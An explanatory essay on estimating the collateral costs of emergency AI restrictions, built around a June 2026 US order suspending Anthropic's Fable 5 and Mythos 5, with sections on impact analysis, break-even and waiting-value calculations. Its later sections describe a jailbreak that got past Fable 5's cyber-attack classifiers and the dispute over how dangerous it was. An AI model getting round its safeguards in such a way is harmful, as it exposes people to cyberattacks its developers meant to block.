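# Estimating the Collateral Costs of Emergency AI Restrictions

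## What the collateral costs of an emergency AI restriction are

An emergency restriction is a binding limit on a product, service or activity that a government imposes within hours to weeks, without the usual consultation or analysis. Governments have used such limits on medicines, aircraft and stock trading, and more recently on AI systems. The limit is meant to prevent some harm, but it usually also affects people who have nothing to do with that harm. Their losses are collateral costs, which are harms the restriction causes that are not part of its purpose, whoever bears them.

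At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. So it switched off both models for every customer that evening.

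Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The order would have cut off anyone planning a cyberattack with that jailbreak, but it also cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the order also affected foreign employees at other US companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Rennolds (2026), in *'Wake-up call'*, quotes the British member of Parliament Al Carns as saying that British researchers were studying the model, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Carns was making a political appeal and named no hospital, so his remark is better evidence of who lost access than of how much they lost.

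The size of the loss depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the restriction. Conditions on the day before the order are often a poor estimate of it. US companies' use of Chinese AI services surged in June 2026, the month of the suspension, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. The order may well have caused some of that surge. But the same article describes the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moving much of its AI use to Chinese models because of soaring fees, and some open models cost as little as a twentieth of what Mythos does. Part of the shift would have happened anyway and belongs in the baseline.

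### The kinds of cost

The most familiar collateral cost is lost output, meaning work that people finish late, badly or not at all because a tool is gone. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the productivity of software developers in Italy fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023.

Some direct losses would not appear in a count of finished work. In July 2026 a Chinese rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI-companion apps, and *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users are grieving. This was an ordinary rule, not an emergency order, but a sudden block could cause the same grief.

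Chilled research is lawful and useful research that people delay, drop or move because of a restriction or the fear of one. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gave roughly 200 organizations a preview of Mythos after the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. After the June order, the agency learned it would get no access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, while the American firms Cisco and Dragos kept theirs. Nobody can say which flaws ENISA would have found. Chilled research is usually hard to measure because work that never started leaves very little to count.

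Displacement is use that a restriction moves to another tool or activity, which may be safer or less safe. One less safe alternative is the "shadow API", an unofficial service that resells access to well-known AI models in places where the developers do not offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini-2.5-flash model scored about 84 percent on a test of medical questions through Google's own service, but about 37 percent through each of the three resellers they examined. They also found 187 academic papers that had relied on shadow APIs. Some operators also collect their users' requests and sell the logs, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. High prices and standing regional limits created this market, so it is evidence of where people go when they lack official access, but not of how many would go there during a block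 of a few weeks.

A restriction can also produce compliance theater, effort that shows obedience to a rule without reducing the risk the rule is meant to address. For example, Anthropic could have answered the June order by asking users to tick a box declaring that they were US nationals, though it did not. An attacker would have ticked the box. Honest foreigners would have lost access, the company would have spent time building the form, and officials might have believed the danger had fallen. That false belief would probably do the most harm, since it can delay a measure that works.

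Lasting effects are costs that continue after the restriction ends, for instance because customers or researchers do not return. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who started using Fable 5 in the three days between its release and its suspension. During those three days, 82 percent of the code contributions in the sample listed Fable 5 as the model used, compared with 27 percent in the two weeks after access returned. The drop cannot all be attributed to the order, because Anthropic capped subscribers' use of Fable 5 during the first week after access returned and had just released another model, and the first three days after a product's release are not a normal period.

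Lasting effects between countries are even harder to estimate. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab says that unilateral control could encourage allies to reduce their dependence on American AI. European businesses have been less eager to do so than their politicians. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that they are resisting calls to buy local because they believe isolation leads to inefficiency.

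In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and ENISA still had no access. Nothing published so far links the exclusion to the June order. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the policy analyst Keegan McBride, who argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, the order and the exclusion may share a cause, and the exclusion might have happened without the order.

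### Losses that belong elsewhere

An intended cost is a loss that the restriction is meant to impose, such as an attacker losing the use of a jailbroken model. The June order named foreign nationals, so its wording covers the British hospital, but whether the hospital's loss was intended depends on the order's aim. The loss is collateral if the aim was to stop cyberattacks, because depriving the hospital of the model was not part of that aim, but it is intended if the aim was to keep an advanced capability in American hands. Estimators have to state which aim they are assuming, and they have to guess when a letter does not explain the concern behind the restriction.

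Transfers between firms also need to be counted separately, because when a customer switches suppliers, the first supplier's lost revenue is the second one's gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer gets $150 worth of use from one AI service and $140 from its rival, and that both services charge $100 and cost the same to run. Blocking the better service would move $100 of revenue to the rival but destroy only $10 of value, so using the blocked company's lost sales to measure the cost to society would overstate it tenfold.

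Transfers are seldom this clear in practice. Shares in the Chinese AI company z.ai rose by over 30 percent on the first Monday after the June order (Fortune, 2026), but z.ai had also just released a new model, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the order. The classification also depends on whose losses count. Revenue that moves from a US company to a Chinese one is a loss in an estimate that covers only Americans, but a transfer in a worldwide estimate.

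Finally, the danger itself would have caused some losses even without a restriction. If Anthropic would have taken Fable 5 down for two days to repair its safeguards without any order, a nineteen-day suspension would have added only seventeen days of lost access. Similarly, some customers might have left after a real attack, and the restriction isn't responsible for losing them. Leaving such losses out of the baseline overstates the costs of any restriction.

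### Two ways to be wrong

A government facing a possible danger can restrict something harmless (a false positive) or fail to restrict something dangerous (a false negative). Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts too slowly may expose citizens to harm, while one that acts without understanding the technology may design its response badly. With the same evidence, a lower threshold for acting means more false positives and fewer false negatives, and reducing both requires better evidence.

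The victims of a needless restriction are harder to see than the victims of a failure to act. After a successful cyberattack on a hospital, the patients can be named, the attack can be dated, and investigators can point to the decision not to act. The harm from a needless restriction tends to be spread thinly. A developer finishes a week late, or a software flaw stays open because the person who would have found it had lost the tool. The developer may never complain, and the people later hurt by the flaw are unlikely to trace the harm to the restriction. This gives officials a reason to prefer a needless restriction to a failure to act, regardless of which error does more damage.

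But while a restriction is in force, its harms can be easier to see than its benefits. Users know what they have just lost, and they complain. Rennolds reports that the Dutch politician Geert Wilders wrote, "I want my #Anthropic Claude Fable 5 back!" If the order did prevent an attack, the people it saved don't know that it saved them. Some dangers that a government allows also cause harm slowly and unnoticed, as when a service leaks personal data for years. So neither complaints nor identifiable victims reliably show which error a government has made.

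### Measuring a cost after the fact

Researchers cannot observe the same country with and without a restriction at the same time, so they look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. They then compare the two groups. A sudden block is often a good natural experiment because the people it affects did not choose it or its date.

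Researchers usually make this comparison with difference-in-differences, which measures the change in an affected group against the change in an unaffected group over the same period. For example, one of two neighboring countries might block an AI system. The invented figures below are the number of tasks an average developer finishes in a month.

| | Before the block | During the block | Change |
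|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the block | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Country without it | 40 | 38 | −2 |

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the block, the blocked country would have had the same change as the other country, a drop of two tasks, perhaps because of a holiday month. Its developers would then have gone from 50 tasks to a baseline of 48. The estimated effect of the block is therefore (44 − 50) − (38 − 40) = −4 tasks, or about 8 percent of 48. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all six lost tasks to the block. Comparing the two countries only during the block would be even more misleading, because developers in the blocked country finish more tasks (44 against 38), which would make the block seem to have helped.

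The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed alike without the block. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish* (2026), which applies the same logic to companies, names two main threats to this assumption. The groups may already have been following different trends, or something else may have affected one of them at the same time.

Researchers can test the assumption with a placebo test, which repeats the calculation in a case where the true answer should be zero. Hua compared Fable 5 users with other developers across two periods when neither group had the model, before its release and during its suspension. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that a project accepted within seven days. The estimated difference was −2.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from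 −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, so there is no clear sign that the groups had drifted apart, but the test can't rule out a drift of several points.

Even a sound comparison can miss part of the collateral cost. Many Fable 5 users moved to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Hua points out that the crowding could have slowed that model down. The comparison group used Opus 4.8 throughout, so any slowdown would affect both groups and cancel out when one group's results are subtracted from the other's. This is useful for studying how good Fable 5 is, but an estimate of collateral cost would then leave out the harm of slower service to thousands of bystanders.

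During the Italian block, developers could still use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and guides to getting around the block circulated online (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*). A study of that episode therefore measures the effects of blocking one product when people had workarounds, which may have cost much less than losing all AI tools would.

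All of this evidence is ex post, meaning researchers measure it after the restriction has taken effect. Hua ran the main data collection on November 2, 2026, four months after Fable 5 came back. The official who signs an order needs an ex ante estimate, made before the order takes effect, and an emergency may leave no time for the formal impact analysis that normally supplies one. Little can be known at that point, as was the case in Italy. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), their first study of the Italian block, Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that its effect on productivity was unclear in advance. Experiments had shown that ChatGPT could speed up coding and writing, which suggested a loss, but there was no reliable data on how many people used it at work, so the loss might also have been close to nothing.

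The size of the danger is just as uncertain in those first hours, and the evidence for it may be a single demonstration that few people have seen. Waiting would improve both estimates, but if the danger is real, people remain exposed to it in the meantime.

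## How regulators estimate costs in advance, and what they skip in an emergency

An official who has months to decide can use a regulatory impact analysis, a formal assessment of a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives before it takes effect. In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires one for economically significant rules, broadly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The instructions are in Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president.

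The version of Circular A-4 in force in 2026 dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in 2023, then rescinded the replacement in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *Federal Rulemaking*, an August 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also identifies the 2003 circular as the guidance.

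The choice of which version of Circular A-4 to use affects whose losses count. The 2003 version tells analysts to focus on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately, so the losses of British researchers cut off in June 2026 would have been left out of the main estimate. The 2023 version gave analysts more room to include effects abroad and let them give extra weight to the losses of poorer people. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports updating the circular, with some caveats.

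The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, has Better Regulation guidelines and a more detailed toolbox. These call for an impact assessment of any proposal likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board then checks the quality of the assessment.

### The steps of an impact analysis

Suppose a regulator is considering suspending an AI coding assistant for two weeks because a researcher has shown that it will help write malicious software. The regulator's analyst must first state the problem and explain why it will persist unless the government acts. Under Circular A-4, the usual explanation is a market failure. Here, the developer does not bear the losses from attacks on strangers, so it may spend too little on preventing them. Stating the problem also settles the aim of the suspension, and that aim determines which losses are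 collateral.

Regulators next set a baseline, which is what they expect to happen without the suspension. If the developer would repair the flaw within four days anyway, the last ten days of the suspension prevent almost no harm, though they cost as much per day as the first four. The circular allows more than one baseline when several futures are plausible.

The analyst then compares alternatives, generally at least three under Circular A-4: the preferred option, a stricter one and a milder one. The regulator could block only requests that look like malware, close the assistant to new accounts, or suspend it for everyone. Much of the collateral cost depends on this choice, because a narrower measure affects fewer innocent users. An official who has an hour to approve a single option in an emergency has no chance to make this comparison.

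To estimate costs, the analyst asks how much people would pay to keep what the order would take away. These costs include late work and abandoned projects as well as money spent on complying with the order. The analyst records transfers between firms separately. Under the circular, the analyst should also consider "countervailing risks", meaning harms to health, safety or the environment that a rule creates while reducing some other harm. These include harms from displacement. For example, if programmers replace the suspended assistant with one that writes less secure code, the suspension has created new security flaws.

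Benefits are harder to estimate, at least for security measures. An agency that wants to require a new kind of seat belt can look up last year's crash deaths, but nobody has a similar record of attacks using an AI capability that is a week old. The analyst can still describe the benefit in words and work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost.

All of these figures are uncertain, and under the circular, analysts should show how the result changes when the assumptions do. For rules with annual effects above $1 billion, they should include a formal analysis using probabilities. They should also discount later costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 percent a year. Discounting barely affects a two-week suspension, but it matters for lasting effects. A loss of $100 million ten years from now counts as about $74 million at 3 percent and $51 million at 7 percent.

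Finally, the analyst reports who gains and who loses, because the total doesn't show how the effects are distributed. A suspension that costs a million users $5 each has the same total cost, $5 million, as one that bankrupts ten small companies worth $500,000 apiece.

Under the EU rules, regulators answer broadly the same questions and also explain how officials will monitor the results. This addition is especially useful here because a regulator who has to plan the monitoring before acting can start collecting data on users and a comparison group while conditions are still normal. After a sudden block, researchers have to reconstruct those data from whatever survives.

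All this takes time. The standard EU consultation questionnaire stays open for twelve weeks. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes and answers comments, and then publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, or 60 days for a major rule.

### Break-even analysis

When the probability of a harm is unknown, analysts can use break-even analysis to calculate how much a rule must reduce the risk for its benefits to equal its costs. Officials then only have to judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

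Let *p* be the probability of the harm without the restriction and *q* the probability with it. If the harm would cost *H*, the expected benefit of the restriction is (*p* − *q*) × *H*. With a collateral cost of *C*, the restriction pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *C* / *H*.

For example, a restriction that costs bystanders $200 million might guard against an attack that would do $50 billion of damage. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.004, so the restriction is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the attack by more than 0.4 percentage points, say from 1 percent to just under 0.6 percent.

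A restriction cannot remove more risk than there was, so how low that bar is depends on the original probability, which *C* / *H* does not include.

| Probability of the attack without the restriction | Share of that risk the restriction must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | More than all of it, so it cannot pay |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 10% | 4% |

If attackers can easily switch to another model, a restriction might remove only a twentieth of the risk. Its benefits would then exceed its costs only if the probability of the attack were above 8 percent. If displaced users create new openings for attackers, the added risk must be subtracted from the reduction.

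The size of the harm, *H*, affects the result just as much, and it is often a guess. If the attack would do $5 billion of damage instead of $50 billion, the restriction has to lower the attack's probability by 4 percentage points. At $500 billion, 0.04 points are enough, and few people could confidently rule out a reduction that small. An official who is free to choose *H* can therefore justify almost any restriction, which is a good reason to publish the threshold for several values of *H*.

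An attacker may also wait until access returns. If the flaw is still there, the restriction has only postponed the harm. The delay has some value because defenders can use it to repair their systems, but the formula as it stands would count the attack as prevented.

A restriction can also pass the break-even test and still be a bad choice. Suppose a narrow restriction costs $20 million and lowers the probability of the $50 billion attack by 0.35 percentage points, while a broad one costs $200 million and lowers it by 0.45 points. Both pass, but the narrow one has an expected benefit of $175 million and a net gain of $155 million, while the broad one has an expected benefit of $225 million and a net gain of only $25 million. The broad restriction adds $180 million in collateral costs for $50 million of extra protection. Break-even analysis therefore works best on the difference between two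 options, which an agency can't calculate if it considers only one.

### The value of waiting

Officials can often act now and reverse the decision later, or wait a few days while someone tests the danger. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of land that a planner could develop now or preserve for the time being. Development was irreversible, but preserved land could still be developed later, when the planner knew more about the value of each use. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count the loss of that later choice as a cost of developing now.

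A hypothetical example shows how much waiting can be worth. A report suggests that attackers can misuse an AI model, and the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. If it is real and the model stays available, an attack costing $5 billion will happen within 30 days, after which a repair will be ready. Suspending the model prevents the attack but costs bystanders $30 million a day. A three-day test will show for certain whether the danger is real.

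Suspending the model for the full 30 days costs $900 million, and never suspending it has an expected cost of $500 million (10 percent of $5 billion). An analyst who considers only those two options would choose not to suspend the model, but both are much worse than using the test. The remaining decision, whether to suspend the model during the three days, depends on how likely a real attacker is to strike in that time.

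| Plan | Expected cost if a real attacker has a 10% chance of striking in the first three days | Expected cost if that chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Never suspend | $500 million | $500 million |
| Suspend for 30 days | $900 million | $900 million |
| Test first, suspend only if the danger is real | $131 million | $231 million |
| Suspend first, restore access if the test finds no danger | $171 million | $171 million |

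Both plans that use the test include $81 million for the chance that the danger is real and the suspension has to cover the remaining 27 days. Testing first adds the risk of an early attack, which is $50 million in one column and $150 million in the other. Suspending first adds $90 million for three certain days of lost access. Testing first therefore costs less when an early attack is unlikely, and suspending first costs less when it is more likely.

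Irreversible effects can change the answer again. If even a three-day suspension drives away foreign customers for good, destroying another $100 million of value, suspending first costs $271 million, and testing first becomes the better plan in both columns. Irreversibility can also favor a delay. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no government can withdraw access to it, so delaying publication for three days preserves the option of restricting access.

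Circular A-4 suggests that an agency short of data consider deferring its decision as an explicit alternative, and weigh the benefits of delay against the costs. The argument for suspending access first and testing afterwards holds only if someone runs the test and officials restore access when the result is reassuring. Without deadlines for both steps, "suspend first" can turn into the $900 million plan.

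### Legal ways to skip the analysis

The Administrative Procedure Act lets US agencies skip public comment for "good cause", when the usual procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*). The agency must publish a brief statement of its reasons. Rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function have a separate exception, which does not require an emergency. Export-control law, which the government used against Fable 5, has its own exemption.

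An agency that skips public comment may still have to estimate a rule's costs. The 1993 executive order still applies to a significant rule issued for good cause, but in an emergency the agency has to follow the normal review only as far as is practicable. Some other analyses, such as the one for small businesses, are required only when the agency has to publish a proposal first.

These exceptions are common. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010 and estimated that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of the others without first publishing a proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of those major rules. Most were probably not emergencies in the ordinary sense, since agencies also use the good cause exception to meet deadlines set by Congress or to make technical corrections.

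The 2026 report covers the 128 major rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 as interim or direct final rules, two types that normally take effect without an earlier proposal. Agencies gave information on economic effects for 66 percent of them. The 55 rules that responded to COVID-19 were less likely to include this information, which GAO attributes to the emergency.

Those figures are only a rough guide to emergency restrictions. The Small Business Administration issued 31 of the 128 rules, and Congress had told it to issue the rules for its pandemic loan program without prior notice. Such rules hand out money, and loan recipients seldom bear the collateral costs that a ban imposes. GAO also recorded only whether the agencies had reported economic effects, and did not judge the quality of their estimates.

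An agency that skips public comment before issuing a rule can still ask for it afterwards. Agencies did so for 99 percent of the interim final rules in the 2026 report, compared with 77 of 123 major rules in the earlier study. For 26 of those 77, they neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing medical condition under the 2010 health care law and drew 4,627 comments. GAO found that when agencies did respond, they often improved the rule, which suggests that the first versions contained errors that the people affected could have pointed out.

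In Britain, the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 required the government to account for the cost of new regulation to business, but its definition of regulation left out measures that would last less than twelve months. Ministers relied on this exclusion when they issued COVID-19 restrictions without full impact assessments. Parliament has since abolished the target for business costs that used this definition. Duration is a poor guide to cost, since closing every restaurant for three months costs far more than a small permanent change to their menus. A government can also stay under the limit by issuing one short measure after another.

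### Urgency in the European Union

The Better Regulation rules let the Commission skip an impact assessment when a proposal is urgent, but for years they did not define urgency. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission had used this exception in three cases. These concerned companies' duty to check for abuses in their supply chains, migrant smuggling, and environmental conditions on farm subsidies. The Commission's reasons for urgency included Europe's competitiveness and protests by farmers.

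The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) found that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had interpreted urgency broadly, had not sufficiently justified it to the public and had not properly documented its departures from the rules. In the supply-chain case, it gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. The Commission replied that the rules are not binding law, that it may apply them in proportion to the case, and that it had collected the relevant evidence.

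In the farming case, the Commission proposed the change on March 15, 2024, and it became law on May 13. According to the complainants, the document used in place of an impact assessment appeared more than nine months after the proposal, too late to inform any vote on it.

The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) sets new minimum requirements in response. A proposal now counts as urgent when the EU must act swiftly to avert significant harm, meet a legal obligation or seize a critical opportunity. The Commission will prepare an impact assessment even for urgent proposals with significant effects, "where feasible". If there is no time for that, it promises a shorter analysis, including costs and benefits, within three months after the proposal. The farm subsidy change took two months to become law, so an analysis that met the new deadline could still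 have come a month after the change was law.

One of the new grounds for urgency is a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the three cases in June, calls this too vague and warns that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. In Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno points out that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board may review whatever evidence the Commission produces, but not whether the matter was urgent. The Commission has since promised that exemptions will be "strictly limited and properly documented", according to *The Commission’s response to our demand* (2026) by the campaign group The Good Lobby. The group replies that requiring the Commission to document its shortcuts does not prevent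 it from taking them.

The three cases concerned proposals for legislation, which Parliament and the member states still had to debate. A regulator that blocks a product under a law already in force does not make a legislative proposal, so these safeguards would not normally apply. The cases therefore don't describe how the EU would switch off an AI model.

### The AI Act's late additions

Lawmakers can also omit analysis when a law takes years to pass. The impact assessment that the Commission published with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that the strict rules for high-risk uses would cover no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). The proposal regulated AI according to its use and required little more than cooperation from companies that supplied general-purpose models to others.

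The member states' governments began adding rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. They agreed on a position on December 6, days after ChatGPT launched. Parliament added its own rules for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators merged the two approaches that December. The merged rules would require every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarize its training data. Providers of the most capable models would also have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

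These rules appear never to have had their own impact assessment. CEPS's *EU policymakers* (2023), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, says the original assessment "certainly didn't contemplate any of these additional provisions". The European Commission says Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, do not in practice assess their own substantial amendments. Parliament used to assess some of them, but the Council never has.

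CEPS considers the additions competently drafted and a response to real needs, despite the missing assessment. It would still have preferred "sunrise clauses", which warn companies that new rules will follow if specified problems persist. These clauses let lawmakers see whether a problem lasts before they impose the cost of new rules.

The Commission's 2026 amendments to the Act, which delay some obligations and soften others, drew a similar complaint. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that opposes much of the package, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says the amendments lacked a robust impact assessment. Loosening a rule can also harm bystanders, so regulators have the same reason to estimate the effects first.

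### How good the estimates are

Hurried analyses tend to be worse, according to two studies by researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. In *Beware the Rush to Presumption* (2012), Christopher Conover and Jerry Ellig examined the interim final rules that US agencies issued in 2010 to carry out the new health care law. They scored the agencies' analyses on matters such as the baseline, the alternatives and the treatment of costs, and found them worse than those for ordinary rules. Patrick McLaughlin and Ellig scored rules from the last year of George W. Bush's presidency in a similar way, and found weaker analysis behind those that agencies had rushed out before the handover.

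Neither study isolates the effect of haste, since rushed rules may also be more political or more complicated than others. A scorecard measures how complete an analysis is, not whether its forecast came true.

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost estimates for 28 rules made before and after the rules took effect. Most of the rules concerned the environment or workplace safety. The earlier estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

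Officials cannot safely mark down a forecast of collateral costs just because agencies overestimated the costs of past rules. Part of the overestimation arose because the rules did less than the agencies expected, for instance because some companies did not comply. In those cases the agencies probably overestimated the benefits too. They underestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution or risk about as often as they overestimated it, except under rules that used economic incentives, where they consistently overestimated it. New technology also made some rules cheaper than expected, but an emergency restriction that lasts nineteen days leaves little time to invent anything. The study also compared only direct compliance costs, so it cannot show whether agencies overestimate or underestimate the costs of chilled research and displacement, which they often do not estimate at all.

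The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, greatly underestimated the cost of Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2003 the commission forecast an average cost of about $91,000 per company per year. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance officers, 217 companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million.

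The two figures are not directly comparable. The forecast left out the fees for the outside auditor's report, which made up about $1.3 million of the survey average. The surveyed companies were also unusually large, with average revenues of $5 billion, and first-year costs include one-time work. Even without the auditor's fees, the reported cost was more than thirty times the forecast.

Much of the difference came from how people complied. Auditors received their detailed standard only in 2004, after the forecast, and companies and auditors documented and tested far more controls than the regulator had expected. An emergency order makes this kind of error even more likely, because regulators have less time to learn how people will comply. For example, an estimate based on the wording of the June 2026 letter would have missed every American customer who lost access.

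## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days before the order, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach to the same kind of danger. His executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for the most capable AI models. Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were skilled enough at cyberattacks to qualify. The president added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

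Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the framework existed. Both products run on the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

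American and British government testers had examined the safeguards before the release. Anthropic says the US government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

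That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a source who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios.

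Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Politico that officials first asked for him around noon and he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Over three calls he defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

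The decision took about a day, but according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that would get the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also poor because the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

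### Two accounts of the same Friday

A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were a last resort, used only "after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave a similar account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Sacks's view, Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute.

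People close to Anthropic dispute that anyone asked for cooperation. They say the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and would not describe the threat. Both accounts could be partly true. The deadline would have passed at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter came, so officials had time to keep asking for cooperation. Anthropic could still have taken those requests for an ultimatum.

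The more important disagreement is about the danger. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks described the jailbreak as exposing a working cyber weapon. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Officials also had Anthropic's own warning that the Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, and they had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. They were baffled that he would not switch off a model with a known flaw.

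Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had uncovered only minor software flaws. When it later tested the claim that other models could do the same, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security specialists soon asked the administration to lift the order.

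Those tests are good evidence that the examples in the Amazon report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on a harder target, which may have been what worried the NSA. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That difference would justify treating Fable 5 differently only if the bypass gave access to abilities that the other models lacked, and Anthropic says it did not.

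Albergotti reports another possible motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. His source did not explain how the White House had learned of this, and Anthropic says officials never raised it. If the suspicion was correct, the order may have cut off an adversary's access, whatever the quality of the jailbreak.

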